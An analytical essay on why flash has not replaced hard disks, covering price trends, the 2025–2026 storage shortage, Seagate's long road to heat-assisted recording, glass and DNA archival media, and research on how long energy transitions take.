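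More cautious forecasts did better. Gupta and Rosenthal had projected prices falling at two rates: 20% a year, which was the industry's figure, and 10%. Three years later, Rosenthal compared the projections with prices that Backblaze, an online backup company, had published. Backblaze paid about 5 cents a gigabyte in 2013 and around half that in 2017, a fall of about 16% a year. Rosenthal had also guessed in 2016 that the rate would drop to single digits. Backblaze's 2017 price and IBM's 2025 average imply a fall of about 6% a year, although the first is what one company paid and the second covers every disk sold.

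### Why flash didn't take over when disk slowed

An old technology that stops improving should be easy to replace, and for a while flash did seem to be catching up with disk. Rosenthal put the price gap between them at a factor of about 12 in 2011 and about 6 in 2016, and it was about 3 in IBM's figures for 2023. In 2016 he thought disk might enter a "death spiral", because flash was taking the market for the most expensive drives, whose sales had paid for new technology, and each drive would cost more to make as volumes fell. A more confident forecast had hard disks extinct by 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Tape Storage Trundles On, Increases Yearly Volume to 128 Exabytes* rejected that forecast, though in a year when disk shipments had fallen by around 35%.

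But Rosenthal had also explained in 2016 why flash might never completely replace hard disks. A factory for modern, layered flash could cost $10 billion. Displacing disks would take about $80 billion of investment, and he argued that nobody would spend it because it wouldn't earn a viable return. He reported that Eric Brewer of Google had similarly concluded in a keynote that year that spinning disk was the only feasible medium for bulk data in the cloud.

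Rosenthal didn't show how he arrived at $80 billion, although it equals eight factories at the price he quoted. One reason the return might be poor is that a company that builds factories also lowers the price of the flash it already sells. IBM's 2025 figures illustrate this. If flash makers had built enough factories to supply all 1,645 exabytes of disk as well as their own 1,000, and the extra supply had lowered the price of all flash to disk's $15 a terabyte, they would have shipped 2.6 times as many bits but earned about $40 billion instead of $66 billion.

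This is probably too pessimistic, because flash is better than disk and buyers would pay more for it. Rosenthal also said that value, not cost, would set the price. In the 2025 example, flash makers' revenue would stay at $66 billion if the average price fell only to $25 a terabyte, about 1.7 times the price of disk. But that would leave them no extra revenue to pay for the factories, so the price would need to be higher still, and fewer buyers would switch.

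The amount of disk storage that flash would have to replace has also grown. Working back from IBM's growth rates gives a very rough estimate of 600 exabytes for disk shipments in 2016. Flash makers passed that level years ago and reached 1,000 exabytes in 2025, so they eventually built enough capacity to supply the 2016 disk market, but by then people wanted much more storage of both kinds.

Ethan Miller, a storage researcher, has suggested a way for flash to become cheap without a wave of new factories. Once chipmakers reach the limits on adding layers and shrinking cells, they will have less reason to re-equip their factories, which will gradually pay off their construction costs. A factory that has paid off those costs can sell flash at a price too low for a new factory to survive. Rosenthal thinks Miller's case for keeping archives on flash deserves a detailed investigation, but the argument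 depends on flash no longer improving, and it is still improving.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Spending on AI data centres then raised demand for both flash and hard disks. According to StorageNewsletter, the market research firm TrendForce reported in September 2025 that the wait for nearline disks had grown from a few weeks to more than 52 weeks because the main disk makers hadn't expanded capacity in recent years. Later that year Kundu, in *Data centers are now hoarding SSDs as hard drive supplies dry up*, cited a report from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, that some waits exceeded two years and that most AI firms were buying QLC flash instead.

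Some buyers did replace disks with flash, but they did so because disks were unavailable, not because flash had become cheap. TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026) describes how the extra orders made flash scarcer and pushed up its price. Contract prices for flash rose 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, 70–75% in the second and 10–15% in the third, according to TrendForce surveys quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Together, those increases roughly tripled the price.

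The figure of 18.6 comes from VDURA's *SSD Prices Settle Into a Costly New Normal at ~6.5x Year-Ago Levels* (2026). VDURA priced a 30-terabyte enterprise SSD with TLC flash at $22,600 in August 2026 and a disk of the same size at $1,216. The ratio had peaked at 23.2 in the first quarter. VDURA's figures are for particular drives and IBM's are for all flash and all disks, so the two series can't be joined into one trend:

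| What is priced | Flash, per terabyte | Disk, per terabyte | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flash and all disks, 2023 | $50 | $16 | 3.1 |
| All flash and all disks, 2024 | $75 | $16 | 4.7 |
| All flash and all disks, 2025 | $66 | $15 | 4.4 |
| 30-terabyte enterprise drives, third quarter of 2025 | $115 | $17 | 7.0 |
| 30-terabyte enterprise drives, August 2026 | $753 | $41 | 18.6 |

IBM's and VDURA's disk prices for 2025 were nearly the same, but VDURA's flash price was much higher than IBM's average. On VDURA's measure, the ratio of flash to disk prices rose by a factor of about 2.7. Comparing IBM's 4.4 with VDURA's 18.6 would wrongly suggest that it more than quadrupled.

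VDURA also sells systems that combine flash with disk, so it benefits if all-flash systems look expensive. It has already revised its published figures once, raising its flash price for the first quarter of 2026 from $10,950 to $17,500. Its disk price rose about 150% in a year. By contrast, Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, reported that its average price per terabyte rose 28% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call*. Large cloud companies with long-term contracts probably pay far less for disks than VDURA's table suggests.

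A rough version of IBM's method also gives a high ratio for 2026, about 14. TrendForce expects flash revenue to rise 29% to about $419 billion in 2027, according to *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That implies about $325 billion for 2026, or about $270 a terabyte if makers ship 1,200 exabytes this year. Raising the 2025 average for disk by Western Digital's 28% gives $19 a terabyte. This estimate combines figures from several firms with a guess at shipments, so the ratio could easily be off by a few points. Still, the gap has clearly grown a lot on either measure.

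By November, spot prices for flash, which cover a small part of sales, had fallen about 20% since mid-to-late October, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*. Contract prices were still rising, but TrendForce expected them to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling after that. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) attributes the expected fall to fast-growing supply and to Chinese cloud companies cutting their 2027 orders by more than American ones had added. The weakness was mostly in flash for phones and computers. TechRadar reports that 20–30% of the world's flash capacity is on older production lines that are poorly suited to data-centre products, so a surplus in one part of the market doesn't quickly relieve a shortage in another.

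Hard disks showed no such turn. In October Seagate said that customers had already claimed most of its nearline capacity for 2028 and that some agreements ran to 2030, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026). Romano said in late November that the gap between supply and demand was still widening.

### Do high prices delay replacement or pay for it?

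The immediate effect is to delay the move from disks to flash. VDURA estimated that a 25-petabyte system for a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips would cost $51.6 million over three years with flash alone, and $12.9 million with about one-fifth flash and the rest disk. Even allowing for possible bias in VDURA's estimates, few buyers who could get disks would pay the difference.

Over a longer period, the high prices could have the opposite effect, because they give flash makers the money to expand. Flash revenue for 2026 will probably be about four times Rosenthal's $80 billion. If makers spent the money on factories and a glut followed, flash could become cheap enough to take over more bulk storage. The ratio in IBM's series was lowest in 2023, when flash prices were depressed.

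So far flash makers haven't spent on that scale. TrendForce forecasts capital spending of $29.9 billion in 2027, up 26.7% but only about 7% of the revenue it expects. Some of that will go on adding layers and moving to QLC, not on new buildings. According to iXBT's *SSD на 256 ГБ за год подорожал в 4 раза* (2026), SanDisk's flash capacity in October 2026 was still about 30% below its 2022 peak, after a year in which the contract price of some drives had quadrupled. As Rosenthal argued, makers who expect prices to fall again have good reason to be careful.

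Profits from the shortage are also paying for better disks. Western Digital and Seagate reported gross margins of around 60%, and Western Digital is spending more on new heads, platters and automation, though not on making more drives. Romano expects the capacity Seagate ships to grow by around 25% a year for the next two or three years. Horizon Technology's *Hard drive capacity race to 100TB* cites a forecast by the analyst Tom Coughlin that the disk industry will ship about 2,017 exabytes in 2026, 23% more than in 2025. TrendForce expects the supply of flash to grow 25–30% in 2027. If both grow at about the same rate, flash won't gain much share of the capacity shipped, however much its makers earn.

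On this evidence, the shortage has done more to delay the replacement of hard disks by flash than to fund it. New factories take years to build, so that could change by the end of the decade. Flash supply growing much faster than disk supply for several years in a row would be a sign of that change.

Romano argues that the price of flash has little effect on Seagate's data-centre sales, because flash and disk do different jobs there. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the AI firms switched to QLC flash when they couldn't get disks, which is evidence against a strict division between the two. But he also said disks make up only a low-to-mid single-digit percentage of large customers' capital spending. If so, cloud companies may care more about getting enough storage of any kind than about which medium is cheaper.

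### Capacity shipped and data stored

These records count the capacity that left factories, so they don't show how much data each medium holds. Some of that capacity is empty, holds duplicate copies or has since been scrapped. If every device lasted five years and shipments had grown steadily at IBM's average rates, flash would make up about 32% of the combined capacity in use, compared with 38% of the capacity makers shipped in 2025. But phones and data-centre disks don't last equally long, and an unused phone may still be full of photographs.

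Estimates of the installed base depend on which devices are counted. Furthur Market Research (2022) includes disks, SSDs and tape made for business use, but excludes storage in phones, PCs and other consumer devices on the grounds that most of their data is backed up in a company's data centre. That is reasonable for planning archives, but it leaves out much of the market where flash has already replaced disks. The estimate also measures the rated capacity of the devices rather than the amount of data stored on them. Owners of large data centres know how much data they keep on each medium but seldom publish the figures. Google has said that the bulk of its data is on disk, but did not give a percentage.

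## From laboratory to volume production: heat-assisted disks and archival media

Shipment records begin when a product goes on sale, and by then engineers may have spent decades on it. A technology's formative phase is the early period of small-scale trial and error before mass production. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), the newest way of writing data to a hard disk, had a very long formative phase. That phase is easy to study because Seagate repeatedly forecast in public when it would end.

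### How heat helps a disk store more

A disk stores each bit in several neighbouring magnetic grains. Random thermal motion can flip a grain, and the average wait before that happens is roughly

$$\tau=\tau_0\,e^{KV/k_BT},$$

where $V$ is the grain's volume, $K$ measures how firmly the material holds its magnetic direction, $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\tau_0$ is about a billionth of a second. If the exponent is 60, a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. Halving the grain's volume halves the exponent to 30, and the grain then flips within about three hours.

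Smaller grains therefore need a material with a larger $K$. Seagate uses iron-platinum alloy grains less than 10 nanometres across, according to SMARTmania's *Kolik dat se ještě vejde na pevný disk?*. But at normal temperatures, the field from a disk's head is too weak to write to such a material.

Heat solves this because a magnetic material's direction becomes easier to change as it warms, and above its Curie temperature the material is only weakly magnetic. During writing, but not reading, a tiny laser in the head sends light to a metal antenna, which heats a spot a few tens of nanometres wide to about 430 °C. The head's magnetic field then sets the magnetic direction of the grains in that spot. The spot cools within a few billionths of a second as the platter carries it away from the heat.

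Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the principle of heat-assisted recording in 1954, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

### Seagate's forecasts

Most of the forecasts below appear in two of Rosenthal's posts, *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (DSHR's Blog, 2016) and *Storage Roundup* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). The last is from DCD, a trade publication about data centres. Seagate announced the general release of a 32-terabyte HAMR drive in December 2024, so the final column shows the time up to that month.

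| Forecast made | What Seagate expected | Expected wait | Wait until general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | HAMR starts to replace the older method in 2009 | 1 year | 16 years |
| 2012 | On the market in 2014 | 2 years | 12 years |
| 2016 | First shipments in 2017 | 1 year | 8 years |
| 2018 | First drives in 2020 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Early 2024 | Full production by the end of March | under 3 months | under a year |

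Between 2008 and 2018, Seagate always expected heat-assisted disks to be a year or two away, while the actual wait fell from 16 years to 6. Tripling its estimates from 2008, 2012 and 2016 would still have given dates that were much too early, while tripling the 2018 estimate would have been about right.

How long HAMR took depends on the starting point. Seagate began work in the late 1990s, about 26 years before general release. Rosenthal dates the first demonstration to 2002, which gives 22 years. The Computer History Museum dates the first prototype to 2012. In his 2026 post on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal also counts from 2012, perhaps because Seagate reached a terabit per square inch that year. The end point is uncertain too. In January 2025 Rosenthal noted that the drives were on Seagate's website but not yet for sale on Amazon, and he dates shipments in quantity to early 2025.

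Forecasts of capacity were also too high. Seagate's 2018 roadmap projected a 48-terabyte drive in 2023 and suggested 100 terabytes might be possible by 2025 or 2026. In late 2026 its largest drive held 44 terabytes. The forecasts became more accurate once the first HAMR drives were shipping. Early in 2024 Seagate projected 4-terabyte platters within a couple of years, and MarketBeat reports that it began shipping them for revenue in late March 2026.

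The 2008 roadmap also scheduled a successor to HAMR, bit-patterned media, for 2013. In these media, each bit has its own prefabricated magnetic island. A 2016 industry roadmap moved the date to 2021. Bit-patterned media are still not on sale, and Seagate's March 2026 slides for the Library of Congress describe a more orderly arrangement of grains as a possible step towards them.

### Why it took so long

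A laboratory drive has to become one that a factory can make by the million and that runs for years without failing. The head has to heat the same few nanometres of its own tip repeatedly without wearing out. A ten-platter drive has twenty heads, one for each surface. If each head had a 99% chance of surviving its service life, 82% of drives would finish with all twenty working. At 95% per head, only 36% would. These figures are illustrative, not Seagate's. Makers can test heads before assembly and discard the bad ones, but that raises the cost of the rest and doesn't catch heads that will fail later.

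Yield, the proportion of good parts that a factory produces, remained a problem after launch. In October 2025, when Seagate was already shipping HAMR drives in quantity, its yields on the newer 4-terabyte platters were still lower than those of the older method, according to StatementDog's *希捷科技 (STX) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Taiwanese summary of a call with analysts.

Then customers have to qualify the drive by testing it in their own systems before they buy in bulk. In early 2024 Seagate expected its major customers to finish within the quarter. By December several had, including one leading cloud provider. All the major cloud companies were using the drives in production by July 2026, according to Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Customers repeat the process for each new generation. MarketBeat reported in late November that, eight months after the 4-terabyte platters began shipping,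 only two large cloud providers had qualified them, and Seagate was holding some unfinished drives in stock while others ran their tests.

BS Teh, Seagate's chief commercial officer, told DCD in 2024 that HAMR had been hard to turn into a product, but that the delay had more to do with the older method. "Existing technology continued better than we had planned," he said, so Seagate kept selling it and pushed HAMR back.

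Teh's explanation is convenient because it makes the delay a choice, and it probably fits the last few years before launch better than the decade before them. He also mentioned that demand for disk capacity had fallen in the previous couple of years, which would have made a launch less urgent. There is some evidence for his explanation in the earlier period too. According to the Computer History Museum, hard disks reached a terabit per square inch in 2014, only two years after Seagate demonstrated that density with HAMR. But growth in density had already slowed sharply by then, and the museum says none of the refinements to the older method brought substantial growth back. If Seagate had had a reliable and affordable HAMR drive in 2015, it would have had good reason to sell it.

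Rosenthal thinks the deeper cause is that getting from a demonstration to volume production becomes exponentially harder and more expensive as a technology nears its physical limits. According to Seagate's slides, the part of the head that writes has to shrink from 642 nanometres on each side at 10 gigabits per square inch to 16 nanometres at 3 terabits. Longer delays might therefore be typical of mature technologies like the disk, and a poor guide to newer ones.

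### Fast growth after a slow start

HAMR spread quickly once it was on general sale. By mid-2026, about 18 months later, it made up around 40% of the nearline capacity Seagate shipped. In October Seagate expected the share to reach half by the end of the year, according to *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год*. 鲍 (2026) reports in *希捷电话会* that total shipments in the quarter to 2 October were 220 exabytes.

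These are one company's figures. Seagate shipped 195 exabytes to data centres in the June quarter, and 40% of that is 78 exabytes. If the whole disk industry ships about 2,000 exabytes in 2026, in line with one forecast, and Seagate's rivals ship hardly any HAMR drives, HAMR accounts for about 15% of all disk capacity sold.

The quick growth makes sense because customers had little to change. A HAMR drive fits the same slot as the one it replaces, and Seagate had tested early versions as "plug and play replacements". Seagate could also convert its production gradually while keeping the number of drives it makes fairly stable. A storage medium that needs its own robots, readers and software wouldn't have these advantages, so it might not grow this quickly even after a successful launch.

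### A product can launch and still fail

Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint in 2015 as a memory chip that would be much faster than flash and cheaper than ordinary working memory. Intel had products on sale by 2017, under the name Optane, but Micron abandoned the technology in 2021 and Intel began to wind it down in 2022. The chips worked, but they cost far more per byte than flash and too few customers needed the extra speed. Low sales also gave the makers little chance to bring the cost down.

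Similarly, in 2023 Sony and Panasonic cancelled a 1-terabyte version of their archival optical disc, a descendant of Blu-ray, because the market was too small (Rosenthal, *Archival Storage*, DSHR's Blog, 2025).

Archival storage is for data that people need too rarely to justify disks or flash. Owners accept slow access to save money, so they spend little. Tape cartridges brought in about $0.5 billion in 2021, less than 2% of disk revenue, according to figures in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The cartridges are also a small part of what an archive costs. In Rosenthal's example, an IBM tape robot starts at $20,000 and takes about $4,000 worth of tapes, so free tapes would save the buyer only a sixth of the total. Reports of a new medium usually stress its density, which can reduce only the cost of the media and the floor space.

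### Glass

Microsoft's Project Silica got further than most. A femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses, makes tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a plate of glass, and a microscope reads them. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, the team stored 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* describes the use of ordinary borosilicate glass, the kind found in ovenware. Accelerated ageing tests at 440–500 °C suggest that marks in this glass would last more than 10,000 years, though that is a large extrapolation.

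Writing is slow. One beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so filling the 4.8-terabyte plate takes about 17 days. Splitting the laser into four beams raised the speed to 65.9 megabits a second, in the cheaper borosilicate glass, which holds about 2 terabytes per plate. Such a plate would take nearly three days. (Rosenthal credits the team with hundreds of megabytes a second, but 65.9 megabits is only about 8 megabytes. He may have had a whole rack of writers in mind.)

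More lasers would solve this, but prices start at around $50,000 each. Archiving a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a month would take about 47 four-beam writers running continuously. If their lasers last five years, they add about $39 to the cost of each terabyte, compared with total media costs of about $15 for disk and $2 for tape. This isn't a full comparison, because tape also needs drives and robots. Simulations suggest that one laser could drive 16 beams, which would cut the laser cost to about $10 per terabyte.

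Microsoft's view is similar. Richard Black, the project's research director, told the Library of Congress in March 2026 that the research had finished in 2025 and that the path to a commercial product was "gated only by the laser" (Black (2026), in *Project Silica*). He announced no product and was happy for others to build on the published work. TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years* interpreted this as the end of the project.

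Rosenthal thinks glass has the best chance of any new archival medium, but predicts it will fail. The femtosecond lasers it needs would get cheaper if people bought a lot of them, but archives alone won't buy enough, and nobody has found another mass market. HAMR avoided this problem because disks already sold in huge numbers. Seagate makes its own lasers for the heads, and produced tens of millions of them in a single quarter of 2026.

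### DNA

DNA storage is much further from the market. In 2019 Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated an automatic device that took 21 hours to write 5 bytes and read them back. By 2024 Cheng Zhang and colleagues had stored data by attaching chemical marks to existing strands of DNA, which avoids building new strands for each file. They stored 269,337 bits, including pictures of a tiger and a panda, at about 40 bits a second.

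Rosenthal compared this with the petabyte a month that Facebook was archiving a decade earlier. A petabyte is $8\times10^{15}$ bits and a month is about 2.6 million seconds, so Facebook needed to write about 3.1 billion bits a second. That is about 77 million times 40 bits a second, a gap of nearly eight orders of magnitude. Rosenthal wrote "nearly 11", which doesn't follow from his figures. Even with the smaller gap, the speed of writing DNA would have to double every year for 26 years to reach what Facebook needed in the 2010s. A four-beam glass writer would need to be 47 times faster to reach the same rate.

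An estimate that speed will double every year may be too cautious, since chemical reactions can run in parallel and a new method could bring a sudden jump. But speed isn't the only problem. Two researchers from the University of Washington pointed out that the usual technique for copying DNA doesn't copy the new marks, that reading any one file would mean reading the whole collection, and that the method costs more than earlier kinds of DNA storage. Those were already too expensive, and Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage* describes the technology as working "at a price no one can pay – yet".

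### Will anything replace tape, disk and flash by 2036?

Lauhoff and Shahidi concluded in March 2026 that there would be no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. They work for IBM's tape business, which would lose customers if a better archival medium appeared, and they had made much the same claim about archives the year before. Rosenthal, who doesn't sell storage, agrees about the difficulties. In early 2025 he judged that glass and DNA storage were both more than five years from market.

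The history of HAMR supports them. It improved a product that its manufacturer already made and customers already bought, yet it still took 22 years from the first demonstration. A new medium that isn't on sale in 2026 would have to develop faster than that and win over customers who have no equipment for it. IBM's forecast seems likely to be right about the market as a whole, though one company could still adopt a new medium for its own archives.

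### A few large buyers

That possibility matters more than it once did, because a few cloud companies now account for most of the demand for bulk storage. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues argued in 2020 that one of these companies could launch a new medium with its own orders. They also noted that cloud customers pay for a promised level of speed and reliability, not for a particular medium. The provider can therefore move their data from disk to something else without telling them. The new equipment doesn't have to be shaped like a disk drive either, as long as it fits through the loading dock and within the building's power budget.

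Facebook did something like this more than a decade ago, with racks that each held 10,000 Blu-ray discs of 100 gigabytes, or a petabyte per rack. The discs were cheap, at about 80 cents each or $8,000 per rack, because manufacturers already produced them for consumers. Facebook had found a new use for a mass-produced medium, which is much easier than starting production of a new one.

Microsoft had a better opportunity than anyone to take a new archival medium from the laboratory to volume production. It had the medium, an archive service that could use it, and researchers who had argued that a single cloud company was big enough to support one. It finished the research without announcing a product. Other cloud companies might have shared the cost, but Rosenthal expects them to be reluctant to trust their archives to a competitor's technology.

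Concentrated buying seems to help most once a product is ready. HAMR could go from general release to 40% of Seagate's nearline capacity in 18 months partly because a handful of customers place most of the orders. Those customers could do little to shorten the two decades of engineering that came first. They might be able to shorten that stage for a technology whose only remaining obstacle is cost, but none has yet chosen to. Microsoft says glass is such a technology.

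### The trouble with famous delays

Rosenthal calls HAMR his "go-to example" of how long storage development takes, and has written about its missed deadlines for twelve years, starting in 2012. 3D XPoint, which went on sale two years after it was announced, and Seagate's 4-terabyte platters, which arrived on time, attract much less attention. Because long delays get more coverage than punctual releases, anyone who estimates a typical delay from well-known examples will probably get a number that is too high.

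Average delays are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out media that never reach the market. HAMR's delay can be measured only because HAMR eventually worked. Someone who looks only at successes will be too optimistic about a technology that is still in the laboratory.

A better sample would include every technology on a roadmap published in advance, whether or not it succeeded. Of the two new recording methods on Seagate's 2008 roadmap, HAMR was 15 years late and bit-patterned media are 13 years late so far. But two is a very small sample, and Rosenthal has kept returning to that roadmap because it was so wrong.

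## How long past energy transitions took

Energy history covers more technologies and a much longer period than the history of data storage, but estimates of how long an energy transition takes still range from one year to well over a century. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a transition, when they say it begins and how much use they require before they call it complete.

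### Coal, oil and gas

Vaclav Smil, a geographer who has written widely on energy history, is the best-known proponent of the view that energy transitions are slow. He tracks them by each fuel's share of world energy use. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) gives Smil's dates. Coal passed 25% in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil passed 25% in 1953, about nine decades after Edwin Drake drilled the first commercial well in Pennsylvania. Natural gas had not reached 25% when Sovacool wrote.

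For most of coal's 500 years there were no steam engines to burn it, so that figure reveals little about how fast a fuel can spread once people have a use for it. Smil also measures the climb from 5% to 25%, which avoids this problem. In the United States, coal took 103 years to reach 5% of energy use but only 26 more to reach 25%. Oil's share there rose from 2.4% to 24% between 1900 and 1925. (Sovacool also reports that American oil took about 80 years to reach 25%. That doesn't fit with 24% in 1925, only 66 years after Drake's well, and may mix American figures with world ones.)

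Smil argues that Moore's law has misled people into expecting energy to change as fast as microchips, which have improved exponentially. This expectation was common. In 2008 Al Gore challenged the United States to get all its electricity from carbon-free sources within ten years. Kramer and Haigh (2009), in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, noted that some people thought the right incentives could make energy change as fast as information technology had. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, Smil estimates that a new energy source needs two to three generations, or 50 to 75 years, to win a large share of the world market.

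His warning is fair, but the comparison is uneven because Moore's law tracks how fast a technology improves, while Smil's series measure each fuel's share of all energy in use. Slow change in those shares doesn't rule out a particular energy technology getting better or cheaper quickly.

A falling share can also give the impression that an old fuel has gone away. Oil overtook coal as the world's largest energy source in the 1960s, but it mostly added to coal rather than displacing it, and world coal use kept growing for decades. If total energy use quadruples while coal's share halves, people burn twice as much coal. Similarly, American hydroelectric capacity tripled between 1949 and 1964 while its share fell from 32% to 16%.

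### From invention to widespread use

Smil's series cover whole fuels. The most careful comparison of individual technologies is *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), in which Gross, Hanna and colleagues applied one set of definitions to 13 innovations. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number of units in use first reached 20% of its peak. For ways of generating electricity, they used installed capacity instead of the number of units. If a technology was still growing, they treated the latest figure as the peak.

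The times ranged from 20 years to 69, with a median of 32. These are nine of the 13:

| Innovation and market | Invention | On the market | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| Lithium-ion battery for consumer products, worldwide | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
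| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine other products.

The car's 69 years surprised the researchers because Americans took to cars quickly in the early twentieth century. But the United States had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and it didn't reach a fifth of that number until 1954. Much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population, so the 69 years partly reflect the growth of the country. The 20% test also doesn't measure a technology's market share. Danish wind power passed the test in 1997 because its capacity had reached a fifth of its later level, regardless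 of wind's share of the country's electricity.

Gross and colleagues list LED lights at 24 years, although the transition to LEDs was unfinished and they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. Leaving LEDs out of the 13 technologies raises the median from 32 years to 35.5. The researchers also deliberately chose technologies that people had widely adopted, so the sample contains no failures.

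The study grew out of an earlier review for the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC). UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* says the findings first appeared as a draft working paper. That draft covered 14 innovations, which took a mean of 39 years to go from invention to widespread use, according to the newspaper columnist Gopalakrishnan (2017). Innovations that replaced an existing product averaged 29 years, and those aimed at new markets averaged 42. Slides by the lead researcher, Gross, in *Innovation in energy*, give slightly lower means of 27 and 41 years.

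The review used stricter definitions. A replacement product had to overtake the one it replaced, and a way of generating electricity had to supply 20% of a country's power. Under those definitions, the median for electricity was 50 years, seven more than in the 2018 article. Both versions seem to have covered the same four technologies, so most of the difference probably comes from the stricter definitions.

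Replacements should spread faster than products for new markets, because they can use existing infrastructure, rules and habits. The cathode-ray television took 44 years, and the LCD television that replaced it took less than half as long. But the 2018 article covers only four products for new markets, and two of them, the cash machine and the video recorder, took less than 30 years. The pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small to estimate the difference reliably.

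### The formative phase

Much of an energy transition passes before most people have heard of the technology. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, found that this early period lasted 22 years on average for 16 energy technologies. They used several indicators for its beginning and end. In one version, it starts when a technology has been on sale for two years in a row and ends when 2.5% of its potential users have adopted it.

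By that definition, the 22 years exclude the laboratory work. Bento and Wilson cite a separate study of 30 product innovations in the United States. These innovations took about 30 years to get from invention to the market, and another 14 before sales took off.

During the formative phase, manufacturers make small numbers of many different designs, and customers often wait to see which will become the standard. Suppliers, trained workers, regulations and investors also have to appear. *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2014) describes the usual sequence for energy. Producers first experiment with many small units, then build larger ones to reduce the cost per unit of output, and only then mass-produce the large ones. Skipping the first step is risky because a flaw is much cheaper to fix in a small machine than in a power station.

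The 2016 study tested what affects the length of the formative phase. Ready substitutes for an existing technology had shorter formative phases, which agrees with the review's finding on replacements. The size of the units, how much larger they became, and their initial cost did not seem to matter, although an effect would be hard to detect with only 16 technologies.

### Two "laws" of growth

Kramer and Haigh, who worked on energy scenarios at Shell, described two "laws" of how new energy sources grow, summarised in slides on the US National Academies site. First, a new source grows exponentially for a few decades, by about 26% a year, until it becomes "material", which usually means around 1% of world energy. After that, its growth becomes linear, and it gradually settles at some share of the market.

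According to Shell's *Growing pains* (2009), a new energy technology takes about 30 years to go from its first pilot plants to 1% of world energy when things go well. Output grows a thousandfold over that period, which is tenfold per decade, or about 26% a year.

The second law greatly changes forecasts. If total energy use stayed the same, a source that supplied 1% of it and kept growing 26% a year would reach 10% in ten years. If the source instead kept adding 0.26 percentage points a year, the amount it added in the first year, it would take about 35 years.

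One reason for linear growth is that manufacturers don't want factories that will later stand idle. Suppose a new kind of power station lasts 40 years and will eventually supply 20% of the world's energy. Once it reaches that level, manufacturers need to replace only enough stations each year to supply 0.5% of the world's energy. If they build only enough factories for that, reaching 20% takes 40 years. They could get there in ten by building four times as many factories, but most of that capacity would then go unused. The other reason is that owners are reluctant to retire equipment that still works.

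Neither reason has to hold in future. Manufacturers might accept idle factories later if they expect large profits first, or if a government pays for the factories. Kramer and Haigh derived their pattern from twentieth-century energy sources, and Shell used it to answer critics who thought emissions fell too slowly in one of the company's scenarios. As an oil company, Shell had an obvious interest in the pattern, though that doesn't make it wrong. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) objects to this way of forecasting, arguing that the forces that slowed earlier fuels won't hold back solar power, and solar's growth since 2009 provides a direct test.

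### Sovacool's fast transitions

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, collected ten cases in 2016 to show that transitions can be quick. In nine of them, he counted how many years a technology or fuel took to rise from 1% to 25% of its market. In the tenth, Ontario, the share fell from 25% to zero.

| Place and change | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 2004–2009 | 1 |
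| Kuwait, oil | 1946–1955 | 2 |
| Indonesia, bottled-gas stoves | 2007–2010 | 3 |
| Denmark, combined heat and power | 1976–1981 | 3 |
| Sweden, efficient electronics for office lighting | 1991–2000 | 7 |
| China, improved cookstoves | 1983–1998 | 8 |
| Netherlands, natural gas | 1959–1971 | 10 |
| France, nuclear electricity | 1974–1982 | 11 |
| Ontario, end of coal power | 2003–2014 | 11 |
| United States, air conditioning | 1947–1970 | 16 |

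Some of these changes were very large. China's programme installed improved stoves in 185 million households. Gas rose from 5% of Dutch energy supply in late 1965 to 50% in 1971, after the discovery of a giant gas field at Groningen. The Dutch government closed Limburg's coal mines, which eliminated some 75,000 jobs, and paid for new industries and retraining.

Sovacool concluded that those who say transitions are slow and those who say they can be fast are both partly right, and that a transition's apparent speed often depends on "what or when one counts". He also suggested that future transitions could go faster because people now know more about past ones. That is his weakest argument, since he doesn't show that such knowledge has ever sped up a transition.

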